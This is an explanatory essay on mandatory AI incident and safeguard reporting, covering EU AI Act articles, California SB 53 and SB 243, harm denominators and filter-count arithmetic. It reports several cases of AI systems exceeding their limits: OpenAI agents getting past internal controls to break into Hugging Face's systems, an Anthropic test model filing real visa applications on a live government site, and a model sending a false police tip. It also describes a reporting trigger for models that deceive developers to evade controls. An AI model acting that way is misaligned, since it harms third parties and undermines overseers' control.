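# Proxy indicators and direct harm measures in mandatory AI deployment reporting

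## What AI deployment reports contain and where they measure

AI deployment reporting means giving a public authority information about an AI system that people already use. It covers single events, such as a death or a break-in, and regular figures, such as the number of requests a filter stopped in a year. Laws in the European Union and some American states now require certain firms to report. These can be developers, which build AI models, or operators, which run the services people use. One firm may be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

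Before release, a developer tests a model by giving it prepared prompts, or by asking testers to provoke it into bad behaviour (red-teaming), and checks the replies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe this as testing against anticipated failures under controlled conditions. Because of this control, testers know exactly what went in, can repeat it, and can ask for dangerous things without putting anyone at risk. But they have to think of a failure before they can test for it. After release, people find uses that nobody planned for, and attackers look for ways around the safeguards. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, add that a model combined with other tools can gain abilities that are hard to predict.

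Information from the field is not necessarily good. Stein and colleagues draw on evidence from other industries and claim only that monitoring there has been at least partly effective, and more so where somebody acts on the results. In their transport example, accident monitoring and investigation sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

An authority could learn three kinds of information after a model's release. Integration information covers which applications and industries use the model. Usage information covers what people do with an application, and impact and incident information covers the effects on people and society. Different firms hold different parts of this information. The host, which runs the model on its servers, knows the volume of traffic. The operator receives the conversations, which users often expect it to keep private. If a person runs a freely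 downloadable model on a home computer, probably no firm holds any information about that use. An injury may also not appear in any firm's records.

### From a request to a harm

A hypothetical chatbot handles 10 million conversations a week. In 10,000 of them, the user shows signs of suicidal intent, and in 500 of those 10,000, the chatbot gives a harmful reply, such as one that describes a method. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real product. Within the example, they are the true numbers, which an observer would reach by reading every conversation without error. The firm does not know them and has to estimate them with imperfect tools.

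Each of these conversations follows the same path:

1. The user types a request.
2. A filter, typically a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), screens the request. It may block the request, let it through, or set off some other measure, such as a message with the number of a crisis line.
3. The model writes a reply, which a second filter may screen before the user sees it.
4. The user reads the reply and acts on it, or does not.
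5. A harm follows, or does not.

Other causes also affect whether a user is harmed. A friend may call at the right moment, or the user may have been ill for years before opening the chatbot. A harmful reply is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an injury, and a report that covers only replies omits the hardest step, which is linking them to harm.

A safeguard count is the number of times a protective measure acted, such as requests filtered, accounts banned, or crisis referrals shown. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report a count of this kind. The invented firm would easily obtain the figure because its software writes a log entry each time the crisis message appears. But the firm could not use the log to count the people in distress whom the filter missed.

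The natural measure at the reply is a behaviour rate, the share of real interactions in which the system did some defined bad thing. Among the 10,000 conversations with signs of suicidal intent, the true rate is 5%, or 500 conversations. Estimating it requires examining real conversations, which Sidhu and colleagues describe firms doing in layers. Filters and fast classifiers screen live traffic, slower and more thorough classifiers examine the interactions that the fast ones flagged, and further monitors periodically check the accumulated logs. The thorough classifiers can't find bad replies in conversations that were never flagged, so a sound estimate of the rate also needs a sample of the unflagged conversations.

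A test pass rate is the share of prompts in a prepared test, including a red-team test, on which the system behaved acceptably. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 sets minimum levels for this kind of figure. The rate is measured off the path because testers send the prompts and receive the replies, so nobody is in danger. Suppose the invented chatbot passes 95% of a set of prompts about suicide. Its 5% failure rate equals the 5% behaviour rate, but the match would be luck unless the test prompts resembled the 10,000 real conversations in wording, length and difficulty.

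Only direct outcome measures are taken at the end of the path. They are counts or rates of the harm itself, such as injuries, deaths, money lost or people wrongly refused a service. The invented numbers do not include one, and the firm's own logs would not either. Relatives, hospitals and coroners are more likely to know about the harm. Sidhu and colleagues write that developers and operators may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, so detection depends entirely on the people affected. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the percentage is weak evidence about self-harm. If anything, a firm's monitors should catch a fault in its own servers more easily than an injury in somebody's home.

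Safeguard counts and test pass rates are proxy indicators. Firms report them in place of harm because they are easier to observe and people think they rise and fall with it. A behaviour rate lies between a proxy and an outcome because it measures how often the system did something to real users, but not the consequences.

### The duties as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the firm that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider may be the developer or the operator. The Act calls AI "high-risk" when it has certain listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or is part of certain regulated products. It uses "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models.

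| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom | From when | Point on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Harm |
| EU general-purpose AI code, monitoring measure | Providers that signed the code | Monitoring of models in use | AI Office | Code published 10 July 2025 | Open; the provider picks the method |
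| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | A monitoring plan and data on performance | Kept on file; no regular filing | Formally 2 August 2026; in effect 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Open; the provider picks the measures |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, within 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | As for Article 72 | Harm |
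| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | 1 January 2026 | Mostly harm; in one case the model's behaviour |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | New York State | 1 January 2027 | As for SB 53 |
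| White House demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, immediately | Federal officials | October 2026 | The model's behaviour or harm |

The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article from the legal commentary publisher Mondaq. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and a firm should check its triggers and deadlines in the statute because they may differ from California's.

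### How the Omnibus changed the European dates

Older guides give 2 August 2026 as the date when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. That date is still formally correct, but it is now misleading because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main requirements for them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the Omnibus gives them no new date. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms in its chart of the Act's dates that general application still begins in August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates (FPF, 2026).

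So the two articles apply, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. Until it does, the articles probably cannot bind anyone. This is an inference from the structure of the Act. The Omnibus does not state it, and an authority might argue otherwise.

Even after 2027, the duties will not cover every high-risk system. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

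Guidance is also late. The European Commission opened a consultation on Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the final guidance had still not appeared when FPF published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in the summer of 2026. For Article 72, the Omnibus replaced the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is that providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. Without a common template, two providers of hiring software may track quite different quantities, and an authority will struggle to compare them.

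### Where each duty measures

Articles 55 and 73 require reports of "serious incidents", so they measure harm after it has happened. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that near misses fall outside the definition. The definition's scope is disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past internal controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not do the same for future ones.

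Three of the four reporting triggers in California's SB 53 also depend on harm. They are death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the fourth, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York first planned thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but later adopted California's definition.

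For the invented service, these triggers leave most of the path unobserved. The 500 harmful replies a week would not by themselves trigger a report under Article 73 or SB 53. Article 73 would require a report of a user's death if one of the replies had contributed to it and the chatbot counted as high-risk, though an ordinary chatbot may well not. SB 53 would very likely still require no report, because a single suicide does not involve stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe.

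Article 72 and the monitoring measure in the general-purpose AI code could cover the middle of the path, but neither specifies what a provider must count, so a provider could stop at safeguard counts or do the extra work of estimating a behaviour rate. The code is also voluntary, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. The AI Office can, however, request information directly. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the Office sent its first binding requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, and that one set covered how they monitor models in use. Such requests can obtain figures that no standing duty covers, but only from the firms and at the time the Office chooses.

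American federal policy has moved towards reporting on model behaviour. On 16 September 2026 the broadcaster CNA still found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Firms had to report only if another rule applied, such as the securities rule requiring public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts the demand but names no statute behind it. The task force has put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

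Alongside the demand, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the firm is harmed. Hoefer's example is a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. A count of harms would be zero, while a count of model behaviour would be 20 or one, depending on how the rules group repeated acts. The case is also hard to classify as testing or deployment, because the model was being tested but the website was live.

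Another episode Anthropic disclosed shows a limit of the deadlines in the table. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police learned of it in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before the firm knew. The 15-day limits in Article 73 and SB 53 start when the firm learns of the incident, so a firm that takes two months to notice one can still report on time.

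## Defining the harm and the number it is divided by

A serious-incident report under Article 73 or SB 53 describes one event. A regulator can add such reports up, but the total depends on more than how dangerous the system is. Suppose people complain about 1 in 50 of the invented chatbot's harmful replies (also an invented figure). The firm's weekly complaints are then:

10,000 conversations with signs of suicidal intent × 5% with a harmful reply × 2% complained about = 10 complaints

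A year later the firm receives 20 complaints a week. The chatbot may have become worse, twice as many people in distress may be using it, or a news story may have prompted more people to complain. Doubling any one of the three terms gives 20.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors: the scale of use, the frequency of harm per use, and how readily people notice and report it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, treats noticing and reporting as separate factors. The distinction matters when a firm installs better filters, because its count of bad replies will go up even if the chatbot behaves as before. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Santoro advised a project involving some of the same organisations.

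Reporting bias is hard to correct for. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that adjusts for reporting delays, which can run to months, and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in risk from a rise in public attention. Both corrections rely on reported incidents, so they would not recover the 98% of harmful replies that nobody complained about.

The other two factors come apart once there is a figure for exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur:

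harm rate = number of harms ÷ exposure

### Finding a denominator

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where this problem largely doesn't exist, since a regulator can divide crashes by miles driven. That seems too optimistic. The American road-safety regulator requires firms to report certain crashes, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the data are not adjusted for exposure and that several reports may describe the same crash.

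Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the mileage themselves, by combining an industry association's totals with milestones announced by Waymo, the largest American operator. They arrived at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. They found 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. On those figures, reported crashes nearly doubled while the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

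The 2025 mileage depends on a guess about Waymo's market share. The researchers averaged two estimates, 49% and 68%. The second is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. Using 49% alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and 68% alone about 7.5. The rate falls from 9.4 in either case, but the single figure of 5.4 makes the size of the fall look much more certain than it is.

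Lin and colleagues note that a fair comparison of two firms requires similar places, road types and driving conditions as well as good mileage data. Similarly, a chatbot service for teenagers and one for office workers could have different rates of harmful replies, even if both run on the same model, because their users bring them different conversations.

In other areas, people use rougher proxies for the denominator. For deepfake software, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* builds its denominator from GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that programmers give to projects they like. Stars don't measure use, because someone who stars a tool may never run it or may make thousands of images with it. For hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, but the useful denominator would be the number of hiring decisions that AI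 shaped, which nobody knows.

### How the choice changes the answer

The invented firm could truthfully report a harm rate of either 0.005% or 5%. The first is its 500 harmful replies divided by all 10 million conversations, and the second is the same 500 divided by the 10,000 conversations in which a user showed signs of suicidal intent.

The rate per conversation is also easier to improve. If a contract with schools brings the firm another 10 million conversations a week about homework, it halves to 0.0025%. People in distress get the same replies as before, so their rate stays at 5%.

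Health care offers less obvious choices. Santoro sets out three possible denominators:

- **Model output.** This counts every prediction, risk score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds, and current records rarely allow anyone to trace an injury back to a particular one.
- **AI-assisted decision.** This counts each time the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these with better logging, but most electronic records do not mark them.
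- **Patient encounter.** This counts every visit in which an AI system was active. It is the easiest to approximate, but it treats a visit where the AI did something trivial the same as one where it drove the diagnosis.

Each choice gives a different rate for the same injuries and, in Santoro's view, implies a different account of who is responsible.

A widely used hospital model shows how far apart such figures can be, although the studies measured the accuracy of its alerts and not harm to patients. The model, supplied by the software company Epic, scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found that 13% to 26% of the patients it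 flagged developed sepsis, depending on the health system. Only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the alert threshold came in the four hours before sepsis.

Most of this gap seems to come from the four-hour limit rather than the unit of counting, even though the median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores but accepted sepsis at any later point in the stay, the share went back up to between 13% and 26%.

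The unit of counting did matter in a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Using an eight-hour window before sepsis for both counts, they found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and about 24 when they counted predictions. The second figure is closer to what a clinician answering the alerts would experience.

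Chatbots raise the same question because conversations vary widely in length. One harmful reply in 1,000 is only 0.1% of the replies, but it makes the whole conversation harmful. Mengesha and colleagues note that some of the people in publicised suicide cases had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Those cases would be nearly invisible in a rate per message.

### Writing the question down

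Mengesha and colleagues suggest fixing these choices in advance with a question in four parts, which they call SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation

The general form is "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The authors modelled it on a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. For the invented service, it could read:

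> In how many conversations on the service [subject] where the user shows signs of suicidal intent [opportunity] does the chatbot give a harmful reply [risk event] each week [timeframe]?

The true answer is 500 out of 10,000. "Harmful reply" still needs a written definition. A description of a method clearly counts, but a sympathetic reply that never mentions getting help is harder to classify. If one firm counts such replies and another does not, they will report different rates for identical conversations.

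The denominator could also count users instead of conversations, or only users under 18. Santoro argues for breaking health-care denominators down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Likewise, if a sixth of the chatbot's conversations came from teenagers, its 5% rate could be made up of 3% for adults and 15% for teenagers.

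The question becomes much harder to answer if the risk event is changed, as in "Among users who show signs of suicidal intent, how many injure themselves within 30 days?" Answering it requires a direct outcome measure, which the firm's logs cannot supply. Even a complete answer would not show that the chatbot caused the injuries, because that requires a comparison with people who did not have the AI's help, as Santoro says of clinical decisions.

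### Chatbots and self-harm in the United States

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these, per calendar year, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts or failed to discourage them. They found no public source with a complete count, so they built one in three steps:

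1. **Users.** They started from ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which were 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They took 18% of these to be American, then scaled up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. **Exposure.** They multiplied by 0.15%, which was OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent.
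3. **Bad replies.** They assumed that 60% of these conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

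A regulator who saw only the middle row would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. With the first row added, chatbots appear to have become safer per conversation, while the total number of bad conversations grew. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating" and use "escalating" for cases where exposure and the rate both rise.

To show how sure they were, they also drew random sets of harm and exposure figures and classified each set. 95% of the draws fell within a factor of two of each harm figure and a factor of 1.5 of each exposure figure, in either direction. They report that 58.6% of the sets were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

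These percentages are scores penalized for disagreement about the direction, not plain probabilities. With the same inputs, the researchers' formula classifies about 82% of the draws as mitigating and 14% as escalating, with the rest too flat to classify. The researchers then subtract the 14% from the 82%, divide the remaining 68% or so between the two categories in the original proportions, and label everything else unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, and a reader who takes it as the chance that the rate fell will underestimate the researchers' confidence.

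A more serious problem is that the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though this estimate calculates harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share. If step 1 overstates the number of American users, the first two rows are both too high but the rate stays the same. Neither rate was measured, since the 60% for 2024 is the assumption from step 3 and the 33% for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period.

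### Which conclusions survive

The estimate defines "harm" as a conversation in which a chatbot replied badly, so it does not support any conclusion about injuries. It includes no figure for how often such conversations end in an injury, and that share may have changed. Most of the publicised suicide cases involve teenagers, who are also drawn to companion chatbots designed to agree with them. If more of the bad replies went to teenagers in 2025, injuries could have risen even as the rate of bad replies fell.

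The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are also unreliable, because the bad-reply shares behind them come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If the true shares were all a tenth as large, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

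The researchers' main defence of their method is that a bias that stays the same in both years cancels out, so the tenfold error would not affect the trend. I think this defence is good where the bias is stable, but there are reasons to doubt that it is stable here.

One reason is that another of OpenAI's comparisons shows a smaller improvement. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer bad ones from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, whereas going from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%. If the October model halved the bad replies and the August model made no difference, the yearly rate would fall by about a fifth instead of almost half.

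The other reason is that Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's improvement to every chatbot, while OpenAI's share of users was falling from around 80% to around 60%. If the rate for all the other chatbots had stayed at 60%, the overall rate for 2025 would be a little over 40%.

The rate still falls under both of these variations, but neither allows for any chatbot getting worse or for people in distress moving to chatbots that were already worse, and the estimate has no data on either possibility. The evidence for a fall is stronger for ChatGPT alone, because OpenAI also estimates that bad replies fell by 65% as it introduced new safeguards, though OpenAI is assessing its own product. A fall in ChatGPT's rate in late 2025 is therefore likely, and a fall across all chatbots is plausible.

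The rise in exposure is the safest conclusion, because the number of users grew so much that the share in distress would have had to fall by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025 to keep exposure from rising. The estimate applies OpenAI's 0.15% to other firms and to months long before OpenAI published it, and OpenAI says such figures may change materially. It also counts users, not conversations, so someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once.

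Whether the total number of bad conversations was still rising by the end of 2025 depends on the timeframe. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period, and their inputs imply that one occurred. Assuming steady growth in users, bad conversations would have climbed to more than 600,000 a month in July 2025, then dropped to about 130,000 in December, well below the 2024 average of 200,000. If the clinicians' 52% is used instead of the fall to 8%, the December figure would be more than 400,000, over twice the 2024 average. Determining which estimate is closer would require monthly counts from the firms, using the same definition of a bad reply throughout.

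## Counts of filtered requests, refusals and referrals

A firm can read safeguard counts from its logs. A monthly count of bad replies would take far more work, because a person or program would have to examine the replies. How well a safeguard count reflects danger to users depends mostly on the errors of the detector that produces it.

### What a filter count adds up

Every filter misses some conversations that it should flag and flags some that it should not. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the filter flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The count is then:

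filter count = true cases × sensitivity + non-cases × (1 − specificity)

In the invented service, a true case is a conversation in which the user shows signs of suicidal intent. There are 10,000 of these a week, which leaves 9,990,000 non-cases. Suppose the filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, and that the user sees a crisis-line message whenever it flags a conversation:

10,000 × 90% + 9,990,000 × 0.5% = 9,000 + 49,950 = 58,950

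About 85% of these flags are false alarms, even though the filter wrongly flags only 1 in 200 harmless conversations. Harmless conversations outnumber true cases by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. They might come from a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* or somebody who says a deadline is killing them.

Now suppose the firm raises the filter's threshold, which is the score a conversation needs before the filter flags it. Sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 99.9%:

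10,000 × 80% + 9,990,000 × 0.1% = 8,000 + 9,990 = 17,990

The count has fallen by about 70%, though the same people had the same conversations. The filter now misses 2,000 true cases a week instead of 1,000, and interrupts about 40,000 fewer harmless conversations with a crisis message. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unwanted message, which the count does not measure.

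Neither 58,950 nor 17,990 reflects the 500 harmful replies, because this filter screens only what the user typed and the model's replies do not affect the count. The count would stay at 58,950 if the firm switched to a model that gave harmful replies in 5,000 of the 10,000 conversations, or if the harmful replies stopped altogether. A crisis message also does not prevent a harmful reply, because a user may see one directly above the other. If the harmful replies were spread evenly over the true cases, 450 of the 500 would come in conversations that the first version of the filter had correctly flagged.

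A count of the model's replies blocked by a filter is a closer measure of harm, but it leaves out the bad replies that the filter missed, which are the ones users saw.

Counts of refusals, in which the model itself declines a request, likewise include some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. Users can also try again after a refusal. Someone who asks for a suicide method in five different ways and gets an answer on the fifth attempt adds four refusals to the firm's count.

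### Why a count rises

The table starts from the first version of the filter and changes one thing at a time.

| What changed | Flags a week | Rise | True cases among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58,950 | – | 15% |
| Twice as many users, with the same mix of conversations | 117,900 | 100% | 15% |
| Twice as many conversations with signs of suicidal intent, in the same total | 67,900 | 15% | 27% |
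| Looser filter (specificity of 99%) | 108,900 | 85% | 8% |
| Better detection (sensitivity of 99%) | 59,850 | 2% | 17% |
| 10 million extra conversations about homework | 108,950 | 85% | 8% |

If the number of conversations in which people are in distress doubles, the count rises by only 15%, even though this is the change a regulator would most want to know about. A contract with schools raises the count by 85%. A doubling of misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, would be just as hard to see in a misuse filter's count if most of its flags were false alarms.

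Extra data would help distinguish these explanations. The total number of conversations is the easiest to provide, and it is enough to distinguish the homework contract from the looser filter, which otherwise look almost identical. A dated record of changes to the filter also helps. Better still, the firm can run the old and new versions of the filter on the same week of conversations, so that any difference between the counts must come from the filter.

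People can also check a random sample of the flagged conversations to estimate how many are true cases. In the table, that number doubles from 9,000 to 18,000 when distress doubles. But it also rises, to 9,900, when the filter gets better at detection, so a firm that sees a modest rise can't tell from flagged conversations alone whether distress or detection has increased. It would also need to check unflagged conversations, and it would have to review a lot of them, because at the original settings only about 1 in 10,000 is a true case. With good enough samples of both kinds, the firm could correct its count for the filter's errors.

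Apart from the threshold, ordinary design choices can move a count a long way:

- The firm can show the crisis message once per conversation or after every flagged message. If flagged conversations contain four flagged messages on average, the second choice quadruples the count.
- It can train the model to mention a helpline in its own reply and drop the separate notice. Users get the same number to call, but the filter's log may record nothing.
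- It can train the model to refuse requests that the filter used to block, which moves them from one count to another.
- It can switch the filter off in a product where true cases are rare. Doing so for the homework conversations would remove about 50,000 flags a week.

A firm might have good reasons to do any of these, but a firm that wanted to report a favorable number would have many ways to get one.

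Firms also use different methods to detect problems. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes OpenAI's description of its methods, which include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and human review. A firm that used only a blocklist would probably produce a very different count from the same conversations.

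### An account banned before a mass shooting

The committee's analysis also lists cases in which people have alleged that a chatbot contributed to a death or an attack. One of them shows how poorly a count of banned accounts measures harm. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not alert Canadian police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened another account. Court filings allege that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack.

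This account would add one to a yearly total of bans. The ban would look like a success because the detector found the right person and the firm acted, but the total counts accounts, so it would not show that the person came back. The ban would also appear in the figures for 2025, and the deaths in the figures for 2026.

This is one case, chosen for the list because it ended badly, so it can't show how often bans fail. Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. But the case suggests that a regulator should want to know how many banned users return and how many cases the firm passes to the police, as well as the total number of bans.

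### What the counts are good for

The raw count is the right figure for planning reviewers' workload because they have to open the false alarms too. Assuming each flag takes two minutes to review, 58,950 flags take 1,965 hours, which would occupy about 49 people working 40-hour weeks. After the retuning, 15 people could review the flags.

Counts also help staff notice sudden changes. The invented service averages about 8,400 flags a day. If that figure drops to 200 overnight, something has most likely broken, because the number of people in distress is unlikely to fall that fast. A jump might come from a bad software update, a distressing news story or people sharing a new way to get round the safeguards online. Staff can't identify the cause from the count alone, but a sudden change gives them a reason to investigate the same day.

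A count can also show whether a safeguard is running. A service with 10 million conversations a week that reports no crisis messages has a broken filter, a broken log or no filter. A count above zero is much weaker evidence that the filter works well, because a filter that missed nine out of ten true cases would still flag some.

### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, which requires a count of crisis referrals, defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer-service bots and, under certain conditions, video-game characters and smart speakers. The committee that examined the bill in July 2025 thought general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT could fall within the definition.

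The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. They must state how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. They must also describe their protocols for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and for preventing chatbot responses about them. The office then posts data from the reports on its website.

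The bill originally required operators to report different counts. An early 2025 draft on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex required them to tell the State Department of Health Care Services how often they detected suicidal ideation by users and how often a chatbot itself brought up the subject. It also required regular third-party audits. By July, the bill named the Office of Suicide Prevention as the recipient instead and also required operators to publish a summary of each audit.

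| | Version of 3 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Count about users | Times the operator detected suicidal ideation | Times the operator issued a crisis referral notice |
| Count about the chatbot | Times the chatbot brought up suicidal ideation or actions | None |
| Outside check | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |

### The arguments over reporting and audits

A coalition of trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the July version, arguing that annual reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without reducing risk much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *Companion chatbots* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already ran systems to detect self-harm and direct users to help, so it was reasonable to assume that they also tracked how often those systems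 were triggered. The committee accepted that audits might cost money but said they would stop companies from "grading their own homework".

The committee's reply on cost is persuasive for a count of flags, which a firm can read from its logs. It is less persuasive for a count of the times the chatbot raised the subject of suicide, because the firm would have to work out who mentioned it first in each conversation. A filter that screens only users' messages could not do that.

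Senator Steve Padilla's bill changed on 4 September 2025, days before the final votes. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, says that self-reporting replaced the audits and lists the referral count in place of the two earlier counts. The analysis omits TechNet's earlier objection to reports and audits but still includes its objections to the definition and to private lawsuits.

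Neither this analysis nor the Senate's explains why the counts changed. The closest thing to an explanation is in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), which reports that several industry groups had come to support SB 243 as an alternative to a stricter bill on children's chatbots, particularly after winning concessions. Two unnamed people told Lima-Strong that the recent amendments were made in consultation with the governor's office. Padilla confirmed that he was working closely with the office and said there would be no protections unless the governor signed the bill. The governor had vetoed a major AI safety bill the year before. This makes a political compromise likely, but it doesn't show who asked for the referral count or whether anybody thought it was a better measure.

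The groups that withdrew their support focused on other changes. In a letter to Padilla, Sacha Haworth, the executive director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, criticised the weaker protections, the exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay in reporting until July 2027, but did not mention the new count (Haworth, 2025, *SB 243*). Lima-Strong reports that California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also asked for the audits back and warned that the bill could become "an empty gesture".

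Some supporters may not have noticed that the required counts had changed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), dated 11 September, quotes a letter in which the California State Association of Psychiatrists considered the annual report particularly important because operators would report suicidal ideation detected among minors. By then the bill did not require operators to report detected suicidal ideation among users of any age.

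### What the enacted count leaves out

Counting referrals instead of detections of suicidal ideation makes little difference if an operator shows a crisis message at every detection. The two counts differ when a slower classifier or a human reviewer finds signs of suicidal intent hours later, too late for a message to appear in the conversation. If the law required operators to report both counts, the difference would show how often an operator detected distress but had not offered help.

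Dropping the count of times the chatbot raised the subject was the bigger loss, because it was the only figure about what the system wrote. The measure would still have been crude, since it would have counted a chatbot gently asking a worried user about suicidal thoughts the same as a chatbot suggesting suicide. It would also have missed most of the 500 harmful replies in the invented service if users had mentioned suicide first, because a chatbot that then describes a method has not raised the subject.

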